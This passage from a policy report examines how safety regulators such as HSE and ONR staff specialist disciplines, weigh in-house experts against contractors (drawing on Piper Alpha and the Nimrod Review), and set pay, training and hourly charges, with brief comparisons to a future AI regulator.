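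One of them then leaves. The regulator has lost 2.5% of its specialists, but its capacity for explosion work has halved to 180 days a year. It recruits a replacement at once, who needs two years of training before working alone. The remaining specialist spends 30 days a year on that training, which leaves 150 days for assessment, enough for ten cases. After two years, 20 cases are waiting. Once the recruit is trained, the pair again have 60 days a year to spare, enough to clear four extra cases, so the backlog takes another five years to disappear, seven years after the resignation.

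Departures like this would be routine. HSE had a staff turnover of 9.5% in 2024/25. If each of the 40 specialists had that chance of leaving, independently of the others, the regulator would have a 98% chance of losing at least one of them in any year and a 17% chance of losing both members of some pair. The chance of losing a whole pair would be higher if a rival employer tended to hire people from the same discipline together.

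The regulator could guard against this by employing a third person in every discipline, but that would increase the number of specialists by half, or 20 people. Training some specialists to cover a second discipline would cost less, but it works only where the two are closely related. A mechanical engineer may be able to learn enough about structural integrity to fill in for a colleague, but probably not enough about cyber security. The regulator could also buy outside help, provided someone on its staff could still judge the result.

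HSE has several small teams, including one for wind and marine energy. In 2022 that team had a manager, a team leader and three inspectors, according to Parallel Parliament. HSE had just recruited another inspector, due to start the following month, and a trainee with two years of training left. Specialists and visiting officers from elsewhere in HSE also supported the team. Offshore wind farms don't need an accepted safety case, so a vacancy on this team delays inspections but doesn't keep a wind farm shut.

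Pipeline regulation is closer to the safety case regimes. In *HSE Update* (Cooke, 2023), an HSE manager told pipeline operators that his division had gained four specialist pipeline inspectors. Three had come from industry and would need considerable training before they were fully operational. HSE filled the fourth post by transferring a specialist from another major-hazard team, the division that regulates chemical sites. Offshore recruitment is on a similarly small scale. *Specialist Inspector*, an HSE job advertisement, sought two process engineers to retrain.

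A discipline can also nearly disappear without much effect on total staff numbers. Prospect found that HSE had three occupational physicians, down from 60 in the early 1990s, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Union research reveals cuts at the Health and Safety Executive*. This 95% fall was far steeper than the fall in inspectors as a whole.

A major accident can leave a regulator short of specialists even if none have left. In March 2012 a gas leak shut down Total's Elgin and Franklin fields in the North Sea. Energy Voice reported that the investigation involved 24 of HSE's offshore inspectors, when HSE had 116 offshore staff of all kinds. HSE still had to bring in outside specialists on wells. In 2012/13 the number of other investigations the offshore division started was less than half its average for the previous three years, and its inspections fell by about 15%. Other causes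 may have contributed, but a regulator with few spare specialists in a key discipline should expect an accident to delay its routine work.

### The inspectors before Piper Alpha

Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster examined a much smaller inspectorate. The Department of Energy was responsible for offshore safety until 1991. Two weeks after the disaster, a minister told Parliament that the department employed 37 professional inspectors (Hansard, 1988). Only eight of them inspected installations full time.

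The department had also struggled to fill its posts. In an exchange in Hansard's *North Sea Safety*, the opposition MP Gavin Strang, citing Cullen's report, said that half of the inspectors' posts had been vacant at the time of the disaster, and more than a third at the start of 1990. There were 37 inspectors in post, which would imply about 74 posts in all if half were vacant, so he may have meant one group of inspectors. The minister answered that the government wanted highly qualified people and would have to pay for them.

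Inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly. They had found some faults, including ones for which the department successfully prosecuted the operator, Occidental (government statement, Hansard, 1990). But Cullen found that the inspections had missed several obvious deficiencies. He wrote that "persistent undermanning and inadequate guidance" had made the inspections less effective (quoted in Oil & Gas Journal, 1990).

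Cullen criticised the number of inspectors, but he also questioned "in a fundamental sense" whether the department's type of inspection could ever show how well an operator managed safety. An inspector who looks for faulty equipment may find some without learning why the company failed to notice it. Filling every vacancy with the same kind of inspector would therefore not have fixed the main weakness. Cullen recommended a single offshore regulator within HSE, with its own specialist inspectorate.

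In May 1991, a month after HSE took over offshore safety regulation, its new offshore division had 55 specialist staff. Thirty-six were petroleum specialists, 24 of them in the lowest of four grades, and only four specialised in evaluating oil and gas reservoirs (Hansard, 1991). The government said it was too early to know how many people would assess safety cases, because the rules requiring safety cases did not yet exist.

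By February 1992 the division had 192 staff (Hansard, 1992). Thirty-eight inspectors had moved there from the Department of Energy to do operational work (Hansard, 1992, separate answer). HSE had therefore inherited many of the inspectors whose methods Cullen had criticised, and they now had to learn to judge an operator's whole argument for safety.

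## Deciding what to keep in-house and what to buy from contractors

Few regulators can afford spare specialists in every discipline, so most buy some of their expertise. A technical support contractor is an outside firm or expert that a regulator pays to analyse part of a submission. The regulator still makes the decision, and its own staff must understand the analysis well enough to rely on it.

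### What an intelligent customer can do

People in the nuclear industry call an organisation with this ability an "intelligent customer". ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, uses the term for an organisation that can "understand where and when work is needed", specify it, set standards for it, supervise it, and then evaluate and accept the result.

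ONR asks each company that holds a nuclear site licence to keep enough competent people in its own organisation to control safety at all times, including people who act as intelligent customers for whatever it buys. ONR considers direct employment the most secure arrangement, but it also accepts staff on secondment from a parent company and "embedded contractors", who complete the licensee's training, follow its procedures and need no more supervision than an employee.

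The licensee doesn't have to be able to do the detailed analysis itself. If consultants prepare its safety case, ONR expects the licensee to make sure they are qualified, use a suitable method and start from the right data and assumptions. Its staff should also be able to challenge the analysis and take the lead in presenting the argument to the regulator.

ONR wants each licensee to have a "make or buy" policy in which cost may influence the choice but not outweigh safety. A licensee that depends on a single contractor for essential work should consider how scarce the skill is, how much site knowledge the task needs, and how easily it could replace the contractor. ONR says that decisions about contractors contributed directly to the Buncefield oil depot explosion of 2005, the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010, and events during reactor construction at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto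 in Finland. The contractors in these cases all worked for industry, so the cases are only indirect evidence about regulators.

### How far the standard binds ONR

ONR can enforce this standard on licensees because condition 36 of the nuclear site licence requires them to maintain adequate staff. ONR doesn't hold a site licence, and the closest equivalent for a regulator comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation that publishes nuclear safety standards.

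The IAEA requires a regulator to employ enough qualified and competent staff to carry out its functions. In its 2018 guide for regulators, it also recommends that the regulator be an intelligent customer, with at least enough competence in every function to specify the advice it needs and to understand, evaluate and use the advice it gets. The regulator should not delegate responsibility for its core functions, which include assessing safety, authorising activities and inspecting sites.

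The IAEA checks regulators against these standards through peer reviews. IAEA (2024), the report of a return visit to Britain, noted that the first review in 2019 had produced no findings on how British regulators work with support organisations. ONR is held to the standard mainly through peer pressure, because the IAEA could only publish a recommendation if ONR lost its ability to judge contractors' work. ONR, by contrast, can take enforcement action against a licensee that loses this ability.

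A regulator probably needs somewhat more knowledge than ONR's minimum for licensees. It can pay a contractor to repeat a calculation that its own staff could not do. But it also has to find hazards that a safety case leaves out, and its staff must suspect a gap before they can ask anyone to investigate.

### Four tests on one contract

A regulator can check whether it meets the definition by asking whether its staff can specify the work, challenge the method, spot a wrong answer, and defend the decision without the contractor's help.

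Suppose the regulator hires a consultancy to check the explosion modelling for a gas platform. If the regulator asks it only to "review the explosion study", the consultancy will have to decide what to check. A specialist on the regulator's staff would ask for the pressure on the blast wall after leaks of several stated sizes, based on the pipework as installed, which may differ from the original drawings.

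The consultancy then proposes a computer model. The regulator's staff have to ask which experiments the consultancy has compared it with, and whether the setups in those experiments resembled this platform's crowded pipework.

The report gives a peak pressure of 0.3 bar, and the wall can withstand 0.5 bar. A generalist would see a comfortable margin, but a specialist who has seen results above 1 bar for similarly crowded spaces would send the report back, even if they couldn't run the model themselves.

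Now suppose instead that the consultancy reports 0.8 bar and the company's engineers dispute the figure at a meeting. The regulator is making its own decision if its specialist can explain which assumptions produce the high figure and why they are reasonable. A specialist who has to adjourn the meeting and phone the consultancy is in practice leaving the decision to the consultancy.

A regulator could test whether its staff can spot errors in contractors' work by planting an error in an old report from a contractor and asking one of its own specialists to review it. Job titles and training records are easier to collect, but they would show much less about this ability.

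### The Nimrod Review

The Ministry of Defence would have failed these tests with the Nimrod, the Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the wider causes of the loss and published the Nimrod Review in October 2009. He concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

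The danger was that a duct carrying very hot air from the engines ran close to places where leaking fuel could collect. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most probably escaped during mid-air refuelling.

BAE Systems, which was responsible for the Nimrod aircraft's design, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, identifying and assessing the hazards. The ministry's Nimrod project team, the customer, carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser and should have checked BAE's work.

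BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the risk of fire at the hot duct. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained.

The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case without adequate supervision. It did not read BAE's reports carefully before signing them off, and QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading them. The project team then worked through the remaining hazards itself and rated the duct fire "tolerable". Haddon-Cave wrote that the team had "outsourced its thinking".

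The ministry could no longer judge whether BAE had finished the work or how dangerous the duct was. Anyone with time to read the reports could have counted the hazards still open and seen that the work was unfinished, but rating the duct's danger correctly took engineering knowledge. Better engineers would not have been enough if they had been too busy to read the reports, or had shared the widespread assumption that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

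The ministry had also moved much of its expertise out of government. Most of its research agency became QinetiQ in 2001, and the government sold part of the company to private investors two years later. Hiring QinetiQ to monitor BAE did not restore the ministry's own ability to judge BAE's work, partly because nobody settled what QinetiQ should check.

The ministry operated the Nimrod aircraft, so it was more like a licensee buying a safety case than a regulator buying advice. Haddon-Cave recommended "home-grown" safety cases and a more independent regulator for military aircraft. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

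### How ONR and HSE get outside help

ONR commissions expert work through its Technical Support Framework and also has panels of independent experts. Under a framework contract, a public body usually vets a group of suppliers and agrees terms with them in advance, then places orders as tasks arise. A regulator with such a contract doesn't have to run a full competition in the middle of an assessment. The IAEA similarly recommends that regulators keep a list of qualified experts and arrange in advance how to engage them.

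Technical support is a small part of ONR's costs. ONR spent £2.9 million on it in 2021/22, £1.0 million the following year and £3.6 million in 2025/26, when it made up about 3.5% of operating expenditure. External research and other support cost a further £2.6 million that year. Design assessments depend much more on contractors. Contracts with outside experts made up about 22% of ONR's costs for assessing the UK HPR1000 reactor.

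ONR spent less than half of the £8.0 million it had budgeted for technical support in 2025/26. It had expected its design assessments to need more support. ONR attributes the underspend to the timing of the assessments, the advice they required and its use of its own staff instead. It says the effect on the assessments was minimal.

ONR's £4.4 million underspend shows why contracts suit work that is hard to forecast. At an assumed £1,200 a day, that money would have paid for about 3,700 contractor days, or 17 people working full time for a year. If ONR had recruited 17 permanent specialists instead, it would have had to pay them even when the work did not arrive. But ONR could use its own staff in place of contractors only because some of them had the right skills and enough time. The £4.4 million also overstates the saving, since those staff could have done other work.

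HSE also has its own science laboratory at Buxton in Derbyshire, where scientists study subjects such as fires, explosions and the failure of materials, and help HSE investigate accidents. An inspector who doubts an explosion model can ask a colleague who has run explosion experiments, instead of having to find a consultancy that has not worked for the operator.

A laboratory is expensive to keep because its scientists and test facilities cost money even when inspectors make little use of them. HSE helps pay for its laboratory by selling some of the laboratory's services to outside customers. This creates a conflict of interest if a customer later submits a safety case that relies on the laboratory's work.

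The IAEA advises that a regulator should limit its control over the work of any dedicated support organisation it sets up, so that the experts have enough freedom to pursue an investigation until they can give definitive and independent advice. A regulator that could stop an inconvenient study early would learn less from its own scientists.

### When the contractor also works for industry

A consultancy that knows nuclear plants well has probably learned about them by working for the companies that own them. The £3.6 million a year that ONR spends on contractors, spread over all its disciplines, would not keep many such firms in business. The regulator may therefore find that the best-qualified firm helped to write the safety case, or hopes to win the operator's next contract.

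On the first of these problems, ETSON, a network of European organisations that provide technical support on nuclear safety, says that an expert body may not take on work that could lead it to assess its own work (ETSON, 2013). Individual assessors should not have taken part in the work they assess. The body must also be able to avoid or suspend an assessment if commercial or financial pressure could call its quality into question.

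A regulator can fairly easily check whether a firm worked on a particular safety case. It is much harder to tell whether the firm hopes for future business from an operator, which might lead it to soften its criticism. A firm's attachment to its own methods can also soften its criticism. For example, a firm that has sold the same modelling technique to five operators has a reason not to find fault with that technique in a sixth operator's case.

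Paying contractors by the day can create the opposite bias, because they earn more by raising extra questions, whether or not those questions matter for safety. Fingleton's complaint that outside experts may concentrate on minor detail is consistent with this, although he did not show that payment was the cause.

The IAEA says that members of a regulator's advisory committee should withdraw from any discussion where they may have a conflict of interest. A regulator could apply the same rule to its contractors, require them to declare recent clients, and bar them from working for the operator until some time after the assessment. But strict rules leave fewer firms to choose from. If six firms understand a subject and the operator has used four of them on its project, only two remain, and the operator could hire those too before it submits its case. The regulator can reduce this risk by signing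 its own contracts early.

Some experts at universities and foreign laboratories do not depend on British operators, though they may know less about how the plants run. An AI regulator would face similar choices with outside auditors and evaluators who rely on developers for income or access.

These safeguards matter most where the regulator's own knowledge is weakest. If the regulator has a specialist who can check a contractor's report, that person may notice that the contractor was too lenient with the operator; otherwise, the regulator has to rely on the contractor's declaration of interests.

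### Choosing for a scarce discipline

A regulator that needs a rare skill can create a permanent post, share a post with another regulator, sign a framework contract, or use a foreign regulator's assessment.

| Arrangement | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent post | The work arrives every year and requires knowledge of particular sites | The post costs money in quiet years, and one resignation can leave no cover |
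| Shared post | Two regulators each need the skill for part of the year | Both may need the same person in the same month |
| Framework contract | Demand comes in bursts, or the question is narrow | Conflicts of interest, and knowledge that leaves with the contractor |
| Foreign regulator's assessment | Another country has already examined the same design | The law, the site or the version of the design may differ |

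The number of days of specialist work needed each year is a rough guide to whether a permanent post is worthwhile. Suppose a staff specialist costs £140,000 a year with overheads and can spend 180 days on assessment, which comes to about £780 a day. A contractor charges £1,200 a day, and a staff specialist spends a quarter of a day specifying and checking each day of contractor work, which adds about £195 and brings the total to £1,395. A permanent post is then cheaper if the regulator needs more than about 100 days a year.

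All of these costs are assumptions, but the time spent checking contractors' work is easy to forget. Because that work must be checked, a regulator with no specialist in a discipline cannot use contractors safely just by buying more of their days. It needs someone in a related discipline who knows enough to do the checking.

A permanent specialist also remembers what an operator promised three years ago and can train a successor. These are reasons to keep a post in-house even when it falls somewhat below the break-even point, particularly in a discipline where most decisions depend on judgement. Contractors are better suited to well-defined calculations, because the regulator can describe in advance what a good answer would look like.

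A post shared between regulators makes most sense where they face the same technical question in different industries, such as whether control software is reliable. They would need to agree beforehand whose work comes first.

Nuclear regulators are starting to make more use of each other's assessments. ONR works with the American and Canadian regulators on reviews of small and advanced reactors, and the three are planning a joint pilot review of one topic in a reactor design by the developer X-energy. ONR also belongs to the Atlantic Partnership. It says it is using the partnership to reduce duplication with the American regulator and European partners, and to speed up reviews of designs that another country has already examined.

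A regulator can reuse a foreign regulator's technical analysis more easily than its verdict. An American assessment of how a fuel behaves at high temperature may be just as useful in Britain. But American licensing relies more on detailed rules, while British law requires the company to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. A finding that a design meets the American rules would not be enough to show that it meets the British requirement. ONR would also have to check that the foreign regulator had examined the same version of the design, and find out which parts it had sampled.

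A regulator that relies on a foreign assessment also loses an opportunity to catch mistakes. If two regulators each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw, and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 9%. If the second adopts the first's conclusion, the chance stays at 30%. In practice their errors would not be fully independent, because they use similar methods and read many of the same documents, so a repeat assessment helps less than in this example. It makes sense to accept foreign work on routine topics and repeat some of it where a mistake would be most serious.

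When a regulator cannot fill its posts, it may have to consider contractors. The IAEA reported that HSE had five specialist radiation inspectors, two still in training, and wanted nine. HSE had considered using external consultants but decided that they would not meet the IAEA's expectations for higher-hazard work. The IAEA's reviewers disagreed and suggested that HSE reconsider. IAEA guidance allows outside help as long as the regulator can evaluate it, but HSE's three fully trained inspectors could check only a limited amount of contractors' work on top of their own.

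The Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA) bought outside support for one-off projects, some of them large, while about a quarter of the posts in its radioactive substances unit were vacant. IAEA reported that SEPA would not buy support for its core regulatory duties, because its staff might then leave to earn more as consultants. If they did, SEPA would pay more for the same expertise and have fewer people left to check the work.

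## Recruiting and keeping specialists whom industry also wants

A regulator needs its own specialists to check contractors' work, but operators and consultancies want to hire the same people. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), led by Fingleton, estimated that Britain's civil and defence nuclear sectors employ about 96,000 people and will need about 120,000 by the early 2030s. To fill the new jobs and replace people who retire or leave, employers will have to recruit and train about 40,000 people in five years. The taskforce expected critical shortages of nuclear engineers and of safety case experts.

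### What ONR and HSE offer

In August 2026 ONR was recruiting an inspector in probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how likely different chains of failures are to cause an accident. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Inspector* (2026) lists a salary of £83,292 to £100,032, plus £4,194 for working in London. Applicants needed in-depth experience of the techniques, knowledge of nuclear or another high-hazard industry, and chartered status or an equivalent record.

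ONR reports median pay of £87,184 in 2025/26 for its whole workforce, including administrative staff. A quarter of its staff earned £107,842 or more, so senior specialists and managers can probably earn well above the advertised maximum.

ONR doesn't pay all its specialists on the same scale. In October 2022 it had 409 regulatory staff, of whom 313 were on pay ranges reserved for nuclear safety, according to ONR's *Salary Bands and Role Descriptions* (2023). ONR said the differences arose because it aligned its pay with UK market rates. It had never worked out what it would cost to put everyone on nuclear safety pay.

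The pension is a large part of the offer. ONR paid 28.97% of pensionable earnings into the main civil service scheme in 2025/26, or about £26,000 on a salary of £90,000. A company that contributes 10% would have to offer a salary of about £105,500, or 17% more, to spend the same total on salary and pension. Each year's work at £90,000 adds £2,088 to the employee's annual pension. But a 35-year-old with a mortgage may prefer the higher salary, and a specialist who joins at 58 has little time to build up the pension.

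The clearest direct comparison with industry pay is a review completed in October 2006, which found that nuclear inspectors earned 10–12% less than their industry counterparts, according to Prospect's *Pay crisis threatens nuclear fallout*. Prospect was campaigning for higher pay, but HSE had agreed to the review as part of a pay settlement. If the same gap existed today, ONR's pension could more than make up for it on paper. The gap may have changed a great deal since 2006, and it probably differs between disciplines.

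ONR has been a separate employer since 2014, so its pay doesn't show what HSE offers offshore and chemical specialists. HSE sought 52 inspectors in 2010 even though the coalition government was planning a freeze on public sector recruitment, which shows that it could get round a freeze by arguing that the posts were essential. HRreview's *HSE ‘to hire 52 new inspectors’* repeats a newspaper claim that the inspectors could earn up to £72,000, but that figure is too old to compare with ONR's current salaries.

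Location can affect recruitment as much as a few thousand pounds of salary. ONR inspectors can work from Bootle, Cheltenham or London, and can spend part of their time working from home. The London allowance adds only 5% to the minimum salary, so ONR's offer is worth most to people who live near Bootle or are willing to move there.

People who handle sensitive nuclear information also need security vetting, which can delay a recruit's first day and rule out some foreign candidates. This puts ONR at less of a disadvantage against nuclear companies, because their staff often need vetting too. A regulator that required vetting would be at more of a disadvantage if it hired from an industry that didn't. The government's vetting service charged ONR £2.2 million in 2025/26, which ONR recovered from industry.

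### How long a new recruit takes to become useful

In another recent advertisement, for human factors specialists, ONR (2026) promises new Band 3 inspectors training and mentoring throughout their first year, leading to a full warrant. Band 3 is a main grade for ONR's specialists, and a warrant gives an inspector legal powers, such as the power to enter a site. ONR asks for people who already know their discipline and have worked with safety cases, so they presumably spend most of the year learning to regulate. They have to learn how to choose a sample, how to question a company and when to use the law.

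A recruit can do supervised assessment work during that year, and even an inspector with a full warrant may not be ready to judge the hardest submissions alone. Still, a year is a reasonable minimum for planning. If selection takes three months, and notice periods and vetting take another three, a new inspector can work independently 18 months after the regulator advertises the post.

Regulators that hire less experienced people wait longer for them to be ready, as HSE did with its wind energy trainee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission put new staff through a two-year programme with two rotations, according to Workforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission aggressively expands headcount*. It hired 1,332 people between 2006 and 2008, so it had to train many of them at once.

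Multiplying yearly turnover by the wait in years gives the share of posts without someone who can work independently at any given time. The table applies this to a regulator that wants 60 specialists working independently. It uses the turnover rates of ONR (6.1% in 2025/26) and HSE (9.5% in 2024/25), and the 30-month wait includes two years of training.

| Yearly turnover | Wait for a replacement | Share of posts not covered | Posts needed for 60 independent specialists |
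|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1% | 18 months | 9% | 66 |
| 9.5% | 18 months | 14% | 70 |
| 9.5% | 30 months | 24% | 79 |

The calculation ignores the work that trainees do under supervision, but also the time their mentors lose. A regulator that recruits trainees because they are cheaper may not save much, since it needs 13 more posts in the last case than in the first to get the same amount of independent work.

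### Whether ONR has a pay problem

The taskforce wrote that pay and benefits at several regulators were too low to attract and keep the people they need. It named the Environment Agency, Natural England and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, but not ONR. It said the resulting delays and risk-averse decisions made low pay a false economy. Its recommendation 40 was that, by December 2026, regulators should have the flexibility to improve pay and conditions for roles that need technical expertise.

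In March 2026, ministers accepted in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* that pay for specialised regulatory roles had not kept pace with the skill required, and they added ONR to the list of regulators that needed help. They published no pay figures to support this, and said that work to gather data on roles and pay was still under way.

ONR's own account is more positive. Its turnover fell from 6.7% to 6.1% in 2025/26. With an average headcount of 689, the lower rate means about 42 people left, most of whom retired or resigned. ONR reports that leavers "caused no concern from a capacity perspective".

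The turnover rate is good evidence that ONR was not losing large numbers of staff, but much weaker evidence that it pays enough. The rate covers administrative staff as well as inspectors, and ONR doesn't break it down by discipline. It also leaves out people who saw the salary and never applied. And ONR was cutting its workforce at the time, from 699 people to 679, so it had less reason to worry about departures than a regulator that was trying to grow.

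ONR also has concerns about staffing. It runs retention schemes for staff with niche skills, lists the sector's skills shortage as a continuing challenge, and treats a lack of workforce capability as one of its main strategic risks. Both accounts can be right if ONR keeps most of its staff easily but struggles in a few disciplines. Figures by discipline for vacancies, failed recruitment rounds and rejected job offers would show whether this is true more clearly than the overall turnover rate does.

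The taskforce also gave no salaries or turnover rates for the other three regulators, so its criticism of their pay rests on its own judgement. The government plans to merge the defence regulator with ONR and to deal with defence pay as part of the merger. It will have to decide whether people who do similar work should get the same pay.

The government promised an implementation plan for recommendation 40 by summer 2026 but does not appear to have published one by early October. In July, ONR's *Corporate Plan 2026/27* (2026) set an objective to "retain, attract and train" a highly capable workforce, but the only deliverable under it was to scope an enhanced training programme. ONR had paid consultants for a pay and grading review the year before, so unpublished work on pay may be under way. According to *A radical reset* (2026), a paper from the University of Manchester's Dalton Nuclear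 Institute, the government had proposed little detail on how to carry out the taskforce's recommendations as a whole.

Ministers will also require substantial culture change at the regulators before any pay rise, so that pay doesn't go up while the problems the taskforce identified remain. This protects the companies that fund the regulators, but an engineer with a job offer has little influence over a regulator's culture and may not wait for it to change.

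### The shortage of nuclear inspectors before 2010

The nuclear inspectorate has raised pay to address shortages before. Until 2011 it was the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), a part of HSE. In Hansard's *Nuclear Installations Inspectorate*, a minister said that starting salaries had risen by £4,000 since April 1986 and would rise by another £5,000 in September 1987. HSE had invited several candidates from two state electricity companies to interview. The NII had 127.5 inspectors in November 1988 (Hansard, 1988) and 163 in June 1991 (Hansard, 1991), an increase of 28%. HSE was also planning to expand, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from pay.

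By 2007 the number was back to about 150, according to Prospect, which said the NII was 35 inspectors short for its current work and would need another 30 to 40 for new projects. HSE was keeping inspectors on past the age of 60 just to maintain numbers. Prospect accused the Treasury of obstructing the pay rise that should have followed the 2006 review. The Independent's *Recruitment crisis leads to nuclear safety fears* reports that, because of the pay dispute, inspectors had refused for 18 months to work overtime on the backlog.

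Inspectors received a 15% pay rise in October 2007, according to Prospect's *Nuclear inspectors welcome call for pay boost*. This was more than the pay gap the review had found, but it didn't end the shortage. *Skills shortage threatens Britain's nuclear drive* (Pagnamenta, 2008) reported that only 16 people were working on approving new reactor designs, while HSE said it needed at least 40 for the task. In December 2008 a review led by Tim Stone, a government energy adviser, found that the NII had 169 trained inspectors and needed 228.

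If Prospect's count for 2007 is comparable, the inspectorate had gained about 20 people in two years and was still about 60 short. Industry salaries had been growing faster than inflation, so part of the 15% would have gone on matching that growth. In addition, 50 of about 170 inspectors were due to retire within five years.

Personnel Today's *25% pay increase needed to meet nuclear safety watchdog recruitment target* reports that Stone recommended offering new recruits 25% more pay and giving existing staff a rise. In the meantime, the NII hired temporary staff, relied on French and American regulators for some of the work, and offered recruits up to £15,000 for relocation. The government also proposed offices in London and Cheltenham, where ONR still recruits.

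The regulator later said that higher salaries had improved staffing after January 2009. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulator responds to Sizewell A leak criticism* puts staffing by then at 178, only nine more than Stone had found. The recession may also have helped by making secure public sector jobs more attractive.

The larger increase in specialists came later. In 2022 ONR had 313 specialists on nuclear safety pay scales, 76% more than the 178 employed about 12 years earlier, although the two counts may not cover the same grades. In between, Parliament made ONR a public corporation, which gave it what the UK government calls "organisational and financial flexibility". ONR could then plan its recruitment over several years. A regulator that has to grow quickly would be unwise to rely on a single pay rise agreed after a shortage has appeared.

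### Pay, secondments, apprentices and retired experts

A general pay rise would cost little compared with delaying a reactor. ONR spent £46.6 million on its regulatory staff in 2021/22, so a 10% rise would have cost £4.7 million, or 5.5% of its operating expenditure that year. Operators would pay most of that through ONR's charges, which the government plans to reform. Extra payments to specialists in a few scarce disciplines would cost much less, and ONR already makes some.

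Higher pay does not create more specialists, however, at least not for several years. If ONR outbids an operator for an expert in safety cases, the operator has to find another or buy the work from a consultancy, and the next submission that ONR receives may be worse. It makes sense for a regulator to match industry pay in the disciplines where it keeps losing people, and to spend the rest of the money on training new specialists.

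Secondments use people who already work in the industry. Under the nuclear sector's Interchange programme, staff spend time at another organisation in the sector, and the government wants placements to grow from 20 in 2026/27 to 160 a year by 2029/30. It hasn't said how many of these will involve regulators. ONR employs less than 1% of the sector's workforce, so a proportional share would be about one placement a year, and even a tenth of the total would give ONR only 16 people a year.

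Those 16 secondees would add little assessment capacity if each stayed for a year, because ONR takes about a year to train an experienced recruit to a full warrant. The taskforce mostly saw secondments as a way to help regulators and companies understand each other, and thought they could reduce excessive caution. That is a good reason to have them, and it applies equally to sending inspectors to spend time at a company. But a regulator that needs more assessors should ask for placements of at least two years, or use secondees to advise its own staff. Some employers see the programme as a recruitment tool, which may make them reluctant to lend their best people.

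ONR also trains people from the start of their careers. IMechE's *ONR seeks nuclear engineers* describes ONR's first plans to sponsor university students and hire graduates, when it had 450 staff and engineers were already hard to find. ONR now employs nuclear engineering degree apprentices. They take years to train, since each has to finish a degree and then gain the kind of experience that ONR requires of applicants from industry. An apprentice who has only worked for a regulator may never have had to keep a plant running, and a placement with an operator is one way to get that experience. Few other people move into the job from inside ONR. In 2021/22, only one member of its support staff became a regulator.

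Retired experts can help much sooner. The government has planned one scheme to bring experienced people into training and another to employ senior workers and retirees as "industry associates". A retired explosion specialist who mentors two recruits frees a serving inspector to do assessments, and probably isn't looking for another job in the industry. The taskforce warned that retirees could also bring back outdated methods and overly cautious attitudes. They may stop work at short notice too, so they are better suited to training a successor than to filling a vacancy for long.

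| Source of specialists | Likely wait for independent work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced recruit from industry | About 18 months | Cost, and the operator loses the person |
| Secondee | A year or more after arrival | May leave as training ends |
| Apprentice or graduate | Several years | Little experience of running a plant |
| Retired expert | Can mentor at once; longer for a former industry employee to become an inspector | May stay only a short time |

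The waits in the table are estimates based on ONR's training year.

### Does hiring from industry weaken independence?

A regulator that recruits from the companies it oversees may come to share their view of what is safe. Its inspectors can have the same conflicts of interest as contractors and may be lenient with former colleagues.

Recruiting only people from outside the industry would remove some of these risks, but it would leave the regulator with fewer people able to notice what a safety case omits. Most of ONR's inspectors have worked in the nuclear industry, and the main complaint about ONR is that it is too cautious. An independent study of its culture, which the taskforce cites, found that staff in practice valued reputation and process and were averse to risk. This is evidence against the idea that an inspectorate recruited largely from industry will simply do what industry wants.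 It doesn't prove that former industry staff are never lenient, because an inspector can be strict about paperwork and still overlook a serious flaw.

Secondees are the harder case because they are still employed in the industry and expect to return to their employer. A regulator can keep them away from submissions by their own company and by its direct competitors, whose confidential designs they should not see. Secondees can still train inspectors, help with guidance or work on a different kind of site.

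The regulator can bar permanent recruits from ever assessing their own past work, and from assessing their former employer's work for a few years. It can also have a second specialist check sensitive judgements, and require inspectors to wait before they join a company whose cases they have assessed. But if a discipline has only two specialists and one used to work for a company, nobody can check the other's judgements about that company, and a long wait before taking an industry job may put people off joining the regulator. These problems would be worse for a frontier AI regulator, which would have only a few developers to recruit from, all able to pay far more than ONR.

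Better pay also helps protect independence by narrowing the pay gap with industry. An inspector who could earn 50% more at an operator has a strong reason to stay on good terms with it, which could mean going easy on its safety case.

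## Charging operators by the hour, by levy and for breaches

Operators pay for most of the work of assessing their safety cases, so they usually bear the cost of a pay rise for inspectors. HSE and ONR rely mainly on cost recovery, charging dutyholders what it costs to regulate them. HSE also charges a fee for intervention (FFI), an hourly charge to businesses it finds in material breach of health and safety law. Some regulators abroad use levies, periodic charges set by a formula based on factors such as the size or number of facilities.

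HSE says it charges to make sure that "those creating risk are paying for the regulation of that risk". Where the law doesn't fix the amount of a fee, as with hourly fees, HSE can't charge more than the costs it reasonably incurs.

### How to build an hourly rate

An hourly rate is a specialist's yearly cost, including a share of support staff and overheads, divided by the specialist's chargeable hours. Chargeable hours are those the regulator can lawfully bill to a dutyholder.

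The example below uses a salary within the range ONR advertises and the pension contribution it pays. In 2025/26 ONR spent £20.7 million on travel, training, buildings, IT and other running costs, or about £31,500 per full-time-equivalent member of staff. Each specialist also needs about 0.6 of a support post, based on ONR's 2021 ratio. The figure of £65,000 a year for a full support post, including pension and tax, is an assumption.

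| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Specialist's salary | £90,000 |
| Pension contribution at 28.97% | £26,100 |
| Employer's National Insurance | £12,800 |
| 0.6 of a support post | £39,000 |
| Running costs for 1.6 people | £50,400 |
| Total | £218,300 |

The specialist works about 220 days a year, but spends some of them on training, mentoring, internal meetings and writing guidance. If 180 days are chargeable, at 7.4 hours a day, the regulator can bill 1,332 hours and needs to charge £164 an hour.

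The hourly rate depends heavily on the number of chargeable days. At the same salary, it rises to £197 with 150 days and to £246 with 120. Paying the specialist 10% more would add only about £10 an hour. A regulator that wants to keep its rate down may therefore gain more from cutting internal meetings than from holding down salaries, but cutting training would probably cause problems later.

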